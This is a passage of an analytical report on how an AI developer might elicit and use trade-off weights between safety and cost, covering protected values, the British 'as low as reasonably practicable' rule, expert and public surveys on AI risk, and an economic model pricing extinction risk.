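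Zawadzki and colleagues also varied whether people saw all the costs and risk reductions in advance, and whether they learned the correct answers to a quiz about risk. Neither change had a significant effect. The study reports no strong evidence of anchoring, but its figures contain one sign of it. After the choices, participants said whether they would pay a given price to prevent one death per 1,000, then whether they would pay a higher or lower one. Of those first asked about 400 złoty a year, 44% accepted, while only 35% of those who started at 200 złoty went on to accept 400. The second group may have anchored on the lower price or resented the increase.

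An open question at the end produced an average of 378 złoty and a median of 150. These imply values of a statistical life of 3.8M and 1.5M złoty, so the decision to report an average or a median mattered far more than the cost range. (These answers concern the first death prevented, so they aren't directly comparable with the values in the table.)

An AI developer can use the same arithmetic to check a price. If a severe incident would kill 100 people, one percentage point of yearly risk equals one expected death, so the expert's $80M per point is $80M per statistical life. US federal departments generally use figures a little above $10M. The expert may have good reasons for a higher price, such as injuries, economic damage or a particular aversion to disasters, but the analyst should ask her what they are. She is also pricing a risk to other people, whereas respondents to surveys like the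 Polish one price risks to themselves.

### Refusing to name a price

Some people refuse to weigh safety against money at all. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) studied values that people refuse to trade against others, especially money. They proposed that these protected values are rules about actions rather than judgements about outcomes. In five studies, people who refused trade-offs also tended to consider the amount of harm irrelevant, feel personally obliged to follow the rule, become angry at the suggestion of a trade-off, and deny that one was necessary.

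For example, people with a protected value for forests often say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. Lim and Baron found this in a study of Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. Such people may also refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if their purchase would not affect any trees.

In the additive model, an expert with a protected value for safety would give no points to the cost and delay swings, so her exchange rate would be infinite. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, point out that one infinite price makes a group's average infinite, whatever the others answer. Her influence on the group's result therefore depends on how the analyst combines the answers. Suppose seven colleagues each value a percentage point at $80M, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on safety, cost and delay.

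| How the analyst combines the eight answers | Group's price per percentage point |
|---|---|
| Average of the prices | Infinite |
| Geometric mean of the weights | Infinite |
| Average of the weights | $103M |
| Median of the prices | $80M |

When an engineer refuses to trade safety against money, the analyst should find out why. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* distinguishes people who are unable to make a trade-off from those who are unwilling. If the engineer can't picture a 0.6-point reduction in yearly risk, she needs a better description of it. But if she thinks it is wrong to sell safety, she understands the question well enough, and a clearer chart won't change her answer.

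### How far refusals soften

Baron and Leshner tested whether people would stick to their refusals under questioning. In their first experiment, 50 students considered 13 actions, such as exposing steel workers to hazardous chemicals, and on average called 57% of the actions unacceptable however great the benefits. When an interviewer asked for a benefit that would justify the action, the students found one for about half of these refusals, but they withdrew only about a tenth of all their refusals. In a later experiment, asking people to think of such benefits reduced refusals from 48% to 34% of the actions they were asked about, but had no effect on refusals about other actions.

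Lowering the probability of harm had a larger effect. In another experiment, 49 people judged whether a regulator should approve genetically engineered wheat that might cause allergic reactions, deaths or extinctions. The table shows how often they approved it when its benefit was certain. "Refusers" covers cases in which a person said the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm, or was unacceptable even then.

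| Probability of harm | Approval by refusers | Approval by others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

People with an absolute objection to any risk still approved a risk of 1 in 10 million 43% of the time. They may have treated such a small number as zero. To test this, Baron and Leshner varied the amount of harm from 1 occurrence to 125. Larger amounts also reduced approval, about as much for protected values as for others. People accepted a 1-in-10-million chance of a single occurrence of harm to a protected value more than half of the time.

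The format of these experiments probably exaggerated the softening. Participants saw the probabilities in one table, which suggests that their answers should differ. The computer also rejected any answer that favoured a worse option over a better one, so even answers that varied carelessly would look like sensitivity to risk.

Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held", and suggest measuring trade-offs with small amounts of harm and extrapolating to larger amounts. An analyst who tried the same with probabilities would have to extrapolate a long way for AI safeguards, because the developer's yearly risk is between 1.4% and 2.0%, and refusers in the wheat experiment hardly gave way at probabilities in that range. Scope insensitivity also makes extrapolation less reliable. If an expert would pay $1M to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, simple multiplication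 gives $1B per percentage point, a price she might never accept if asked directly.

People with protected values don't always ignore consequences. The Association for Psychological Science's *Morals do not Conquer all in Decision Making* summarises experiments in which protected values were associated with greater sensitivity to quantity when the task drew attention to net benefits. A security engineer who refuses to discuss the price of safety might therefore care more than others about which of two safeguards prevents more harm. The analyst can ask her to compare safeguards that cost the same, without mentioning money.

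### The case for a limit

Someone who rejects the trade-off may have a considered reason for treating safety as a limit rather than as one weighted attribute among several.

1. A severe incident would mainly harm people who receive none of the money that the developer saves.
2. Above some level of risk, no saving to the developer justifies exposing those people to it.
3. In a weighted sum, a large enough saving can outweigh an increase in risk at any level.
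4. The developer should therefore rule out releases above that level before adding any scores.

The claim about weighted sums needs a qualification. Savings can't exceed the range, so a high enough weight on safety would always outweigh them. But to ensure that no savings on cost and delay could outweigh a 0.6-point increase in risk, the expert would have to raise the safety weight above 0.71. With equal weights on cost and delay, that makes each percentage point of risk worth at least $200M. The developer would then have to pay $20M to remove a tenth of a point even when the risk was already very low. A limit can rule out high risks without putting such a high price on every small one.

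The most disputed premise is that such a level exists. Car manufacturers, airlines and power companies all impose some risk on strangers, and few people think they should all close. Anyone who sets the limit at 1.5% has to explain why it isn't 1.4%, and the answer will probably involve cost. A defender can reply that the level should come from outside the company, for example from a law or the risks the public already accepts in other industries. The people at risk would then have some influence over it, which they lack when a developer's own staff supply the weights.

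A limit also has a practical advantage, because one set years earlier is harder to manipulate than an exchange rate. A manager who dislikes an exchange rate can often get one they prefer by asking a different question. With a limit, the pressure shifts to the risk estimate, since an engineer who reports 1.4% instead of 1.6% allows the release.

Limits alone also give little guidance for choosing among options that meet them. Suppose the limit is 1.5%, one safeguard lowers the risk to 1.5% for $5M, and another lowers it to 0.6% for $8M. A developer that takes the cheapest acceptable option saves $3M but forgoes a 0.9-point reduction that the expert values at $72M. A limit on each release doesn't control the total risk either. Five systems, each with an independent 1.5% yearly risk of a severe incident, together have about a 7% chance of at least one in a year.

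### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law combines limits with a trade-off. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, divides risks into three bands. It generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable. It regards risks below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, an employer has to reduce the risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable*. (These figures concern the risk to one person, so they can't be compared directly with the 2.0% chance of an incident in the invented example.)

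The test for what is reasonably practicable goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it, and may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner must therefore take a precaution even if the sacrifice slightly outweighs the benefit.

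If V is the ordinary value of removing one percentage point of risk, Δs is the reduction and k is the *gross disproportion factor*, the employer may refuse a safeguard only when its cost exceeds

k × V × Δs

The rule therefore has an exchange rate of k × V, which favours safety whenever k is above 1. The Health and Safety Executive has no fixed formula for k. In its evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, it suggested factors of up to 3 for workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high ones.

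The table applies those figures to Package P, which lowers yearly risk by 0.6 points and costs $50M, including the expert's $20M for the delay.

| Factor | Exchange rate | Most the developer would have to pay for Package P | Must it adopt the package? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary comparison) | $80M per point | $48M | No |
| 2 | $160M | $96M | Yes |
| 3 | $240M | $144M | Yes |
| 10 | $800M | $480M | Yes |

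A factor of 1.05 would change the decision, so the rule settles close cases in favour of safety without needing very precise weights. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to save money. But the analyst has to know what V already includes. If the expert set her $80M high because she thinks developers should err on the side of caution, multiplying it by 3 counts that caution twice.

### Thresholds in AI developers' frameworks

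AI developers' safety frameworks also rely on limits, but these usually apply to a model's capabilities rather than the probability of an incident. A *capability threshold* describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as substantially helping someone build a biological weapon. Once a model reaches the threshold, the framework requires stronger safeguards. Capability is a proxy for risk, so the developer still has to judge how much protection is enough, and cost can influence that judgement even if the framework never mentions money.

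Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set a firm limit of this kind by committing the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 made more allowance for competition. It let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it met conditions such as announcing the change publicly.

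In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The report said that under the revised policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The original pledge applied whatever a pause would cost the company, but the revised one applies only when Anthropic can pause without losing its lead.

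This doesn't necessarily mean the company traded safety for revenue. If a less careful developer would take the lead during a pause, pausing might raise the total risk, and the trade-off would be between two kinds of safety. That argument depends on estimates of what competitors would do, and a company with money at stake has an obvious reason to accept it. Outsiders could judge the argument better if the policy stated how large a lead is significant and how much extra risk the company would accept to keep it, which are both parts of an exchange rate even if neither is in dollars.

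### Does every budget imply an exchange rate?

A common reply to people who refuse to price safety is that they already do. Every developer stops short of spending everything it has on safeguards, and the point where it stops shows what it thinks safety is worth. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues similarly describe infinite values as hard to make coherent, because anyone who held one would have to spend everything on it, and anyone who held two would have no way to choose between them.

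People seem to recognise this when they face such a conflict. Baron and Leshner asked participants to imagine being president and having to cut one of two government programmes, such as famine relief and medical aid for the poor. When both programmes were protected, participants said in only 7% of cases that cutting either would be wrong. But in 23% of cases, they said such choices could always be avoided.

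A developer's budget decisions can give rough bounds on how much it values reducing risk. Suppose it pays $30M for a safeguard that cuts yearly risk by 0.6 percentage points, then declines to pay $40M for another that would cut it by 0.2 points. The purchase implies a value of at least $50M per percentage point, and the refusal implies a value of at most $200M. This assumes that the managers knew both options, believed the estimates and were free to buy either. They might have declined the second safeguard because they had run out of chips or doubted that it would work.

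Even when these assumptions hold, the calculation describes what the company did, and its managers may not endorse that. Baron and Leshner point out that people who discover they have violated one of their values may regret the action and keep the value. A manager who learns that her budget implies $50M per percentage point might think the price is about right, or she might be ashamed of the budget. The analyst has to ask her, because using $50M in the next decision would be justified only if she thinks it is about right.

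Inferred rates are still useful for finding waste. Suppose one team spends $10M on a safeguard that removes 0.05 percentage points of risk, while another team has declined one that would remove 0.1 points for $5M. The first decision implies a rate of at least $200M per percentage point and the second a rate of at most $50M, so the two are inconsistent. If the safeguards work independently, replacing the first with the second would save $5M and remove twice as much risk, which is an improvement no matter how much safety is worth.

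A person with a protected value may still object to the swap because it removes a safeguard that is already working. Baron and Leshner found that people with protected values were less willing than others to cause a small harm to prevent a larger one of the same kind, such as causing the extinction of 2 fish species to save 20. The developer could avoid that objection by buying the cheaper safeguard first and then asking whether the expensive one is still worth its $10M.

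## What has been measured about AI safety against cost?

To estimate a trade-off weight between AI safety and cost, an analyst needs a stated reduction in risk, a stated cost, and somebody's judgement that the two are equally important. Hardly any research on AI includes all three. A brief search of preprints found no study that used swing weighting or the direct trade-off method to weigh AI safety against compute. The search could easily have missed journal articles, and developers may keep such exercises private.

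A closely related example comes from software engineering, where swing weighting has been used to prioritise security requirements. *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), which concerns software that adjusts itself while running, mentions this earlier use but prefers the analytic hierarchy process, claiming that it gives more precise priorities. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's internet experiment gives reason to doubt that claim, because the weights from that process depended heavily on how the analyst turned words into numbers.

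Developers have measured what some safeguards cost and how often attackers get past them, but those figures don't show how much anyone would pay for the protection. Researchers have also surveyed experts and the public, and economists have derived a price from theory.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions each round and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons in between. The rounds ran between September and November 2025. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes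 such as more than a million deaths or more than $100B in financial losses.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
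|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The difference between the columns is a stated safety gain, but the mitigations have no stated cost. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left out the cost because a figure such as a percentage of GDP might have anchored the experts on a number they couldn't interpret. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. One might have pictured spending $10B a year on testing and another $300B a year on testing, inspections and secure data centres, and both could have reported a drop of 10 points.

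The term "cost-effective" is also a problem because an expert who values a percentage point at $50B will count more measures as cost-effective than one who values it at $1B. Each expert therefore needed an exchange rate to answer the question, but nobody recorded those rates. Even adding a budget to the scenario would have shown only what a 10-point reduction costs, not the most that anyone would pay for it.

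Saeri and colleagues say that their ranking reflects perceived danger, not a cost-benefit analysis. Their case for more action is that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, and that five of the 24 risks stayed above that level even with pragmatic mitigations. This argument depends on the accuracy of the probability estimates, and they concede that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

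The study also shows how much a looser question can change the order of priorities. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth when those who knew the subject rated severity on the defined scale.

### Priority scores for research

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, did include an amount of money. They invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 rated at least one of the 105 areas. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts said how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

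- Solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI ("importance").
- About $10M of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress ("tractability").

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each research area's average importance rating by its average tractability rating to get a "promise" score. Research on how abilities emerge as models grow ranked first with 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25), although only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. Overseeing and monitoring AI agents ranked fourth with 19.70, based on nine ratings of each kind. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

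The survey includes the $10M cost but no stated safety gain to compare it with. Someone who strongly agrees that an area would "significantly" reduce risk may be very confident about a modest reduction. The importance rating also assumes that researchers solve the area's main problems, whereas $10M may buy only some progress. In the invented example, suppose $10M of research would lower yearly risk by 0.05 percentage points. At $80M per point, that reduction is worth $4M, so the expert should turn down the research even if the area has the maximum promise score of 25.

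Multiplying ratings also makes the ranking depend on how the researchers number the scale. An area rated 5 for importance and 1 for tractability scores 5, which beats the 4 scored by an area rated 2 on both. If the same five answers were numbered 0 to 4, the first area would score 0 and the second 1. The additive model doesn't have this problem, because subtracting 1 from every rating lowers all the totals equally.

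The ranking also depends on the budget given in the question. Experts rated eight areas, including some work on understanding how models work internally and on securing their infrastructure, as highly important, but these areas seemed intractable with $10M over two years. They might have ranked near the top if the question had offered $200M over five years. A funder can't correct for this by adjusting the published scores, because the experts never said how much progress they would expect from a larger budget.

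### Lives and dollars in the definitions of harm

The wording of the questions in both surveys implies a rough exchange rate between lives and money. Each survey defines a level of harm as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. If the two are meant to be equally bad, dividing the damage by the number of deaths gives a price per death.

| Definition | Deaths | Financial damage | Implied price per death |
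|---|---|---|---|
| "Severe harm" in O'Brien and colleagues | More than 100 | More than $10B | $100M |
| "Catastrophic" in Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million | More than $100B | $100,000 |

The first price is a thousand times the second, and US federal departments use a figure between the two, about $10M. The researchers chose these thresholds, so the prices aren't the experts' own. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms grouped at one level may not be equivalent. They first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10B, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that each year.

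This makes the Delphi results hard to convert into dollars, even for someone who knows her own values. An expert who assigned points to "catastrophic" could have had in mind a $100B loss or a million deaths. Lowering the probability of the loss by 10 percentage points prevents $10B of expected damage. Lowering the probability of the deaths by the same amount prevents 100,000 expected deaths, worth $1 trillion at $10M each.

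### What the public chooses

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their conjoint experiment, each participant saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, chose one from each pair and rated both. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg compared how often people chose proposals with each feature, averaging over the others.

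People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time, and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time. This gap of 12 percentage points was roughly four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. It understates the preference for safety when the two proposals had different objectives, because pairs with the same objective pull the averages towards 50%. If the experiment drew the features independently, half of the pairs had the same objective, and people would have chosen the safety proposal about 62% of the time in the other half.

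The preference was in the same direction in every country, although it wasn't statistically significant in China. It hardly varied between AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

However, the proposals gave no amounts for either safety or innovation. One participant might have pictured a slightly worse phone assistant, and another a cancer drug delayed by five years. To get an exchange rate, the researchers would have needed proposals with numbers, such as a yearly risk and a cost per household. Suppose lowering the risk by one percentage point made people 6 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, and adding $100 to each household's yearly costs made them 3 percentage points less likely. A one-point reduction in risk would then be worth about $200 a year to a household.

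Differences between participants are also hard to interpret without amounts. Those who saw AI as riskier favoured safety more strongly. They may care more about safety, or they may have the same exchange rate as everyone else but expect regulation to prevent more harm. Participants with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly. An AI developer's staff probably resemble that group, so their weights may differ from the public's.

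Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American emphasis on innovation is out of line with what Americans want. Their experiment supports the view that Americans want more safety, but it can't show how much more. A person can choose safety when nobody mentions a price and still oppose a particular rule as too expensive. Because of the prominence effect, the same participants might also have favoured safety less if they had been asked to fill in an acceptable cost.

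### Frameworks that assume their weights

Several frameworks for AI decisions do combine safety and cost in a formula. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, score a set of policies as

F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the perceived reduction in harm, C the cost and D the support from members of the public. For political manipulation through AI, the public suggested 31 distinct measures, which can form about two billion different sets. A computer searches these for sets with high scores. A language model, aligned with ratings from members of the public, judges how much each set would reduce the harm.

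Barnett and colleagues chose the weights α, β and γ themselves and varied them to see what would change. With equal weights, the search selected only a few cheap and popular measures, while a heavier weight on reducing harm produced a long and varied list. The choice of weights therefore matters a great deal, but these results don't show which weights anybody holds. The researchers also rated cost themselves, from 1 for measures that fit existing budgets to 3 for those needing substantial new funding or a major change in operations, with 4 for measures that weren't viable. The ratio of α to β is therefore a trade-off between points on two rating scales, neither of which converts into dollars or incidents.

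*The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for governing language models, would have seven groups each propose weights for the risks. The groups include regulators, technical experts, industry and affected communities. A formula then sets each group's influence according to its expertise, how strongly AI affects it and a statistical term. The formula is exponential, so if two groups are otherwise equal and one scores a single point higher on expertise, that group gets 2.7 times as much influence when the coefficient on expertise is 1, and 7.4 times when it is 2. Whoever sets that coefficient could affect the result more than any of the groups.

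*Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (2020) comes closer to elicitation, because a decision-maker supplies the priorities. She compares two standards of fairness with the model's usefulness, and the authors favour the analytic hierarchy process for turning her comparisons into weights. The framework assumes someone has already worked out the costs and benefits of using the model. Fairness is only one part of safety. Lin's experiment also suggests that weights from this process respond weakly to the ranges.

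Safety cases provide another example. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose a score for deciding which doubts about the argument to investigate first:

score = (w_P × probability + w_I × impact) / (w_E × effort)

Here, probability is the chance that the doubt proves justified, impact is the gain in confidence if it doesn't, and effort is the work needed to find out. They apply the formula to two doubts, using hypothetical values and setting every weight to 1.

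| Doubt | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of cyberattack may go undetected for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Managers may resist shutting the system down | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

Barrett and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis to help choose the weights, and say that a method for setting them still needs research. In their example, a sensitivity analysis would not help choose the weights. The first doubt is more probable, has more impact and takes less effort, so it ranks first with any positive weights.

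The weight on effort, w_E, can't change the order in any other example either, because it divides every score by the same number. Barrett and colleagues introduce the weights partly so that a team with few resources can give effort more importance, but doubling w_E just halves all of the team's scores. Subtracting effort instead of dividing by it would solve this.

Setting the other two weights to 1 isn't neutral, because probability and impact cover very different ranges. For the first doubt, probability adds 0.75 to the numerator and impact adds only 0.08. To make the two count about equally there, a team would have to give impact roughly nine times the weight of probability.

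### Deriving a price from a growth model

Economists can calculate a price for safety without surveying anyone, by assuming how much people value consumption and survival. Growiec and Prettner (2026) do this for human extinction in *The Economics of p(doom)*. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe.) They imagine a planner acting for humanity who faces an AI that can do every economically valuable task. The AI might raise economic growth to 30% a year, or it might kill everyone. Assuming nobody can stop its development, they calculate what share of consumption humanity should give up every year, forever, to get the growth without the risk.

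Their answer for removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction is about 70% or more, depending on the growth rate and how heavily the planner discounts the future. This is a full exchange rate, with a stated gain and a stated cost.

Let C_0 be today's consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, g the growth rate and ρ the yearly discount rate. Growiec and Prettner use a logarithmic utility function here, so each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, and they give extinction a value of zero. A safe future is then worth

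W = ln(C_0)/ρ + g/ρ²

A probability p of immediate extinction lowers this value by p × W. Giving up a share s of consumption every year lowers it by −ln(1 − s)/ρ. The planner is indifferent when the two losses are equal, which gives

s = 1 − exp(−p × (ln(C_0) + g/ρ))

The published results fit this formula if C_0 is about 47,000. That looks like yearly consumption per person in dollars, which would mean a person can survive on $1 a year. The last column of the table shows the payments recalculated with a C_0 of 47, which assumes that survival costs $1,000 a year.

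| Growth rate | Discount rate | Published payment to remove a 10% risk | Payment if C_0 is 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 69% | 38% |
| 5% | 3% | 71% | 42% |
| 30% | 5% | 81% | 63% |
| 30% | 3% | 87% | 75% |
| 30% | 1% | 98% | 97% |

The payments remain very large, but they fall by almost half at modest growth rates. The subsistence level matters because it determines how much better being alive is than being dead. With logarithmic utility, a year of life at today's standard is worth ln(C_0) years of consumption, which is 10.8 years in the published version and 3.9 in the recalculated one.

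Faster growth raises the payment because there is more to lose. It also makes the payment easier to bear, because at 30% growth, someone who gives up 87% of consumption returns to their starting level in about seven years.

### The assumption about risk aversion

The results depend even more on θ, the number that controls how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility corresponds to θ = 1. Growiec and Prettner also calculate the highest risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept to have the AI at all. These are the results for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

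| θ | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(The paper gives the third figure as 0.0028% at one point, but its table and its discussion both support 0.28%.)

Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, which they consider realistic given most estimates of how individuals behave. When θ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, however much people consume. With a C_0 of 47,000 and a θ of 1.5, people today are already at 99.5% of that ceiling. Even unlimited growth could add only about half a per cent to their utility, so the planner accepts little risk to get it.

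Under the same setting, a person living on 1/470 of today's consumption would have 90% of today's utility, which few people would accept as a description of their own lives. This is also why the planner would give up almost all consumption to avoid extinction whenever θ is above 1. If the subsistence level C_0 is 47 instead and θ stays the same, people today are at 85% of the ceiling, and the highest acceptable risk rises more than 30-fold, from 0.28% to about 9%.

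Estimates of θ come from people's ordinary economic choices, such as how they spread spending over time. Nobody knows whether the same number applies to their attitude to human extinction, which is why Growiec and Prettner urge caution about the results. An analyst could check by describing the implied trade to people, as she would read an exchange rate back to an expert. If they rejected it, she would have a reason to revise θ or C_0.

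The model also leaves out the possibility that AI could cure diseases and lower mortality as well as raise growth. Charles Jones, an economist whose work Growiec and Prettner draw on, has considered such an AI, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that it would make the gamble more attractive whatever the other assumptions. People would then be weighing one risk of death against another, and a ceiling on the value of consumption would no longer be enough to determine whether the gamble is worth taking.

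### Willingness to pay and optimal spending

Jones has also worked on how much society should spend to reduce the risk, which differs from the most it would be willing to pay. Optimal spending depends on how much risk each further dollar removes. Suppose that spending 2% of consumption a year would lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 1%, and that spending more would not lower it further. With the published settings for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would be willing to give up about 85% of consumption for that reduction, but the optimal amount to spend would still be 2%.

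Growiec and Prettner compare willingness to pay with actual spending, citing an estimate that the world spent about $50M on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. They conclude that underinvestment in safety research is colossal, and more plausible assumptions about subsistence would hardly narrow the gap. But the conclusion also requires that more money would buy more safety. The next $1B would be an excellent purchase under nearly all of their assumptions if it lowered the risk of extinction by even a thousandth of a percentage point, but a waste if the research it paid for changed nothing. O'Brien and colleagues asked experts whether $10M would bring measurable progress in each area, but not how many percentage points of risk that progress would remove.

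## How should weights be elicited and used when they are uncertain?

The expert in the invented example has priced a percentage point of yearly risk at $75M, $80M and $100M, and Package P is the better choice only at $100M. An analyst can't remove all of that spread, but can use a careful procedure to keep avoidable errors from adding to it, and then calculate whether the remaining spread matters.

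### A protocol

1. Agree on the facts first. The engineers estimate what each package does to risk, cost and delay, with an interval for each figure, before anybody gives a weight. Once people know which option the weights favour, they have a reason to shade the estimates.
2. Fix the ranges and keep them in view. The analyst prints "2.0% to 0.5%" or "$60M to $0" beside every question, because people adjust their weights too little when a range changes.
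3. Practise on something familiar. The expert weights rent against commuting distance, then does it again with the rent range doubled. She can see that the weight has to change although her preferences have not.
4. Ask by two methods, in varied order. Half the experts start with swing weighting and half with the direct trade-off method. One method used alone hides its own bias. If everybody starts with the same method, people may carry its numbers over to the other, which makes the two seem to agree.
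5. Translate the answers into plain units. A price of $80M per percentage point is also $8B for each severe incident prevented on average, and the expert may find the second figure easier to judge.
6. Let the expert revise. The analyst shows her the prices that her answers imply and asks which answer she would change, without suggesting the midpoint.
7. Record the reasons, along with the original answers. If her price rises next year, the record will help to show whether she learned something or merely answered differently.

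Some experimental evidence supports using a practice problem. Pöyhönen reports that people who understood the weighting method better showed less of the bias that comes from rearranging attributes. She also recommends combining methods and having people review the results while they are still weighting. Most of her participants were students with no stake in the outcome, and she calls for tests in real applications. Her experiment was about how attributes are arranged, so it doesn't show that practice makes people more sensitive to ranges.

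The crayfish specialist in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* had to compare guaranteed outcomes with gambles. The researchers judged that a short introduction with made-up gambles helped him substantially, but the idea remained difficult, and they recommend having a facilitator present. They also suggest showing experts any inconsistencies in their answers. Their own procedure could not reveal any, because it asked only as many questions as were needed to determine the weights, and finding an inconsistency takes at least one more.

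It also matters which attributes the expert compares with each other, because errors can compound. Suppose she compares safety with cost, cost with delay, and delay with refusals, and overstates the weight of the second attribute by 10% each time. The weight on refusals relative to safety is then 33% too high. If she compares each attribute directly with safety, the error stays at 10%.

Revision is also risky because an expert who dislikes appearing inconsistent may accept the first price she sees. With enough experts, the analyst can test for this by randomising which price comes first. If experts settle near whichever price they saw first, $80M or $100M, the revision step has only anchored them.

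### Finding the break-even weight

Suppose that the expert has been through all seven steps and still stands by both her swing ratings and her trade-off answer. The analyst can now ask how much the difference matters. Keep the safety swing at 100 points and the delay swing at 50, and let C be the points for the cost swing. Package P's lead over the baseline is

40 − 0.5C − 16.7

This is zero when C is 46.7 points, the *break-even weight*, or about $86M per percentage point. Swing weighting gave 50 points and the trade-off method gave 40, so the two methods fall on opposite sides of break-even. To settle the choice, the analyst would have to distinguish a price of $80M per percentage point from one of $86M.

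The break-even price also depends on how much a week's delay costs. If r is the price of a percentage point and d the price of a week's delay, both in millions of dollars, Package P breaks even when 0.6r = 30 + 4d.

| Price of a week's delay | Break-even price of a percentage point |
|---|---|
| $0 | $50M |
| $2M | $63M |
| $5M | $83M |
| $8M | $103M |

(The break-even price was $86M above because 50 points for delay are worth $5.4M a week, not $5M, when the cost swing has 46.7 points.)

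The same calculation can be applied to uncertain facts, such as the yearly risk under Package P. To break even, the package has to lower that risk to 1.45% with 40 points on cost, 1.375% with 50 points, and 1.35% with 53.3 points, which correspond to the expert's lowest price. If further tests put the risk below 1.35%, the package is the better choice at all three of her prices, and if they put it above 1.45%, it is the worse choice at all three. Testing the safeguard might therefore settle the choice when asking more questions about values would not.

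The analyst could report the result like this:

- The expert's answers imply a price of $75M to $100M per percentage point. The choice changes at about $86M, so her answers don't settle it.
- By her own values, adopting Package P would cost her at most about $4M more than it is worth. Rejecting it would forgo at most about $5M.
- These figures assume that the package lowers the risk to 1.4%. Below 1.35% it wins at every price she gave, and above 1.45% it loses at every price.

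Averaging the 40 and the 50 gives 45 points, which puts Package P ahead by 0.8 points. A reader who saw only that result would wrongly think the expert had made up her mind.

The small stakes in the report also reflect only this expert's weights. Someone who values a percentage point at $300M and a week's delay at $5M would count it as a $130M loss if the developer rejected the package.

### Deciding with a set of weights

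A break-even calculation changes one number at a time. When several weights are uncertain, the analyst can keep every set of weights that fits the expert's answers and check which option ranks first under each. The answers can be intervals, such as "the cost swing is worth 40 to 53 points", or comparisons, which translate into linear inequalities. For example, "I'd rather have the full improvement in risk than the full improvement in cost" becomes w_S ≥ w_C.

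With three attributes, the comparisons in the next table each leave a region of possible weights with straight edges. An option's lead is a weighted sum, so its highest and lowest values occur at corners of the region. If an expert ranks the swings in the order safety, cost, delay, the corners are the three extreme sets of weights that SMARTER averages. At these corners, Package P leads by 0.40 with all the weight on safety, trails by 0.05 with half each on safety and cost, and trails by 0.14 with equal weights.

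The analyst can also calculate the share of the region in which Package P wins. If the lead is a at one corner of a triangle and −b and −c at the other two, that share is

a² / ((a + b)(a + c))

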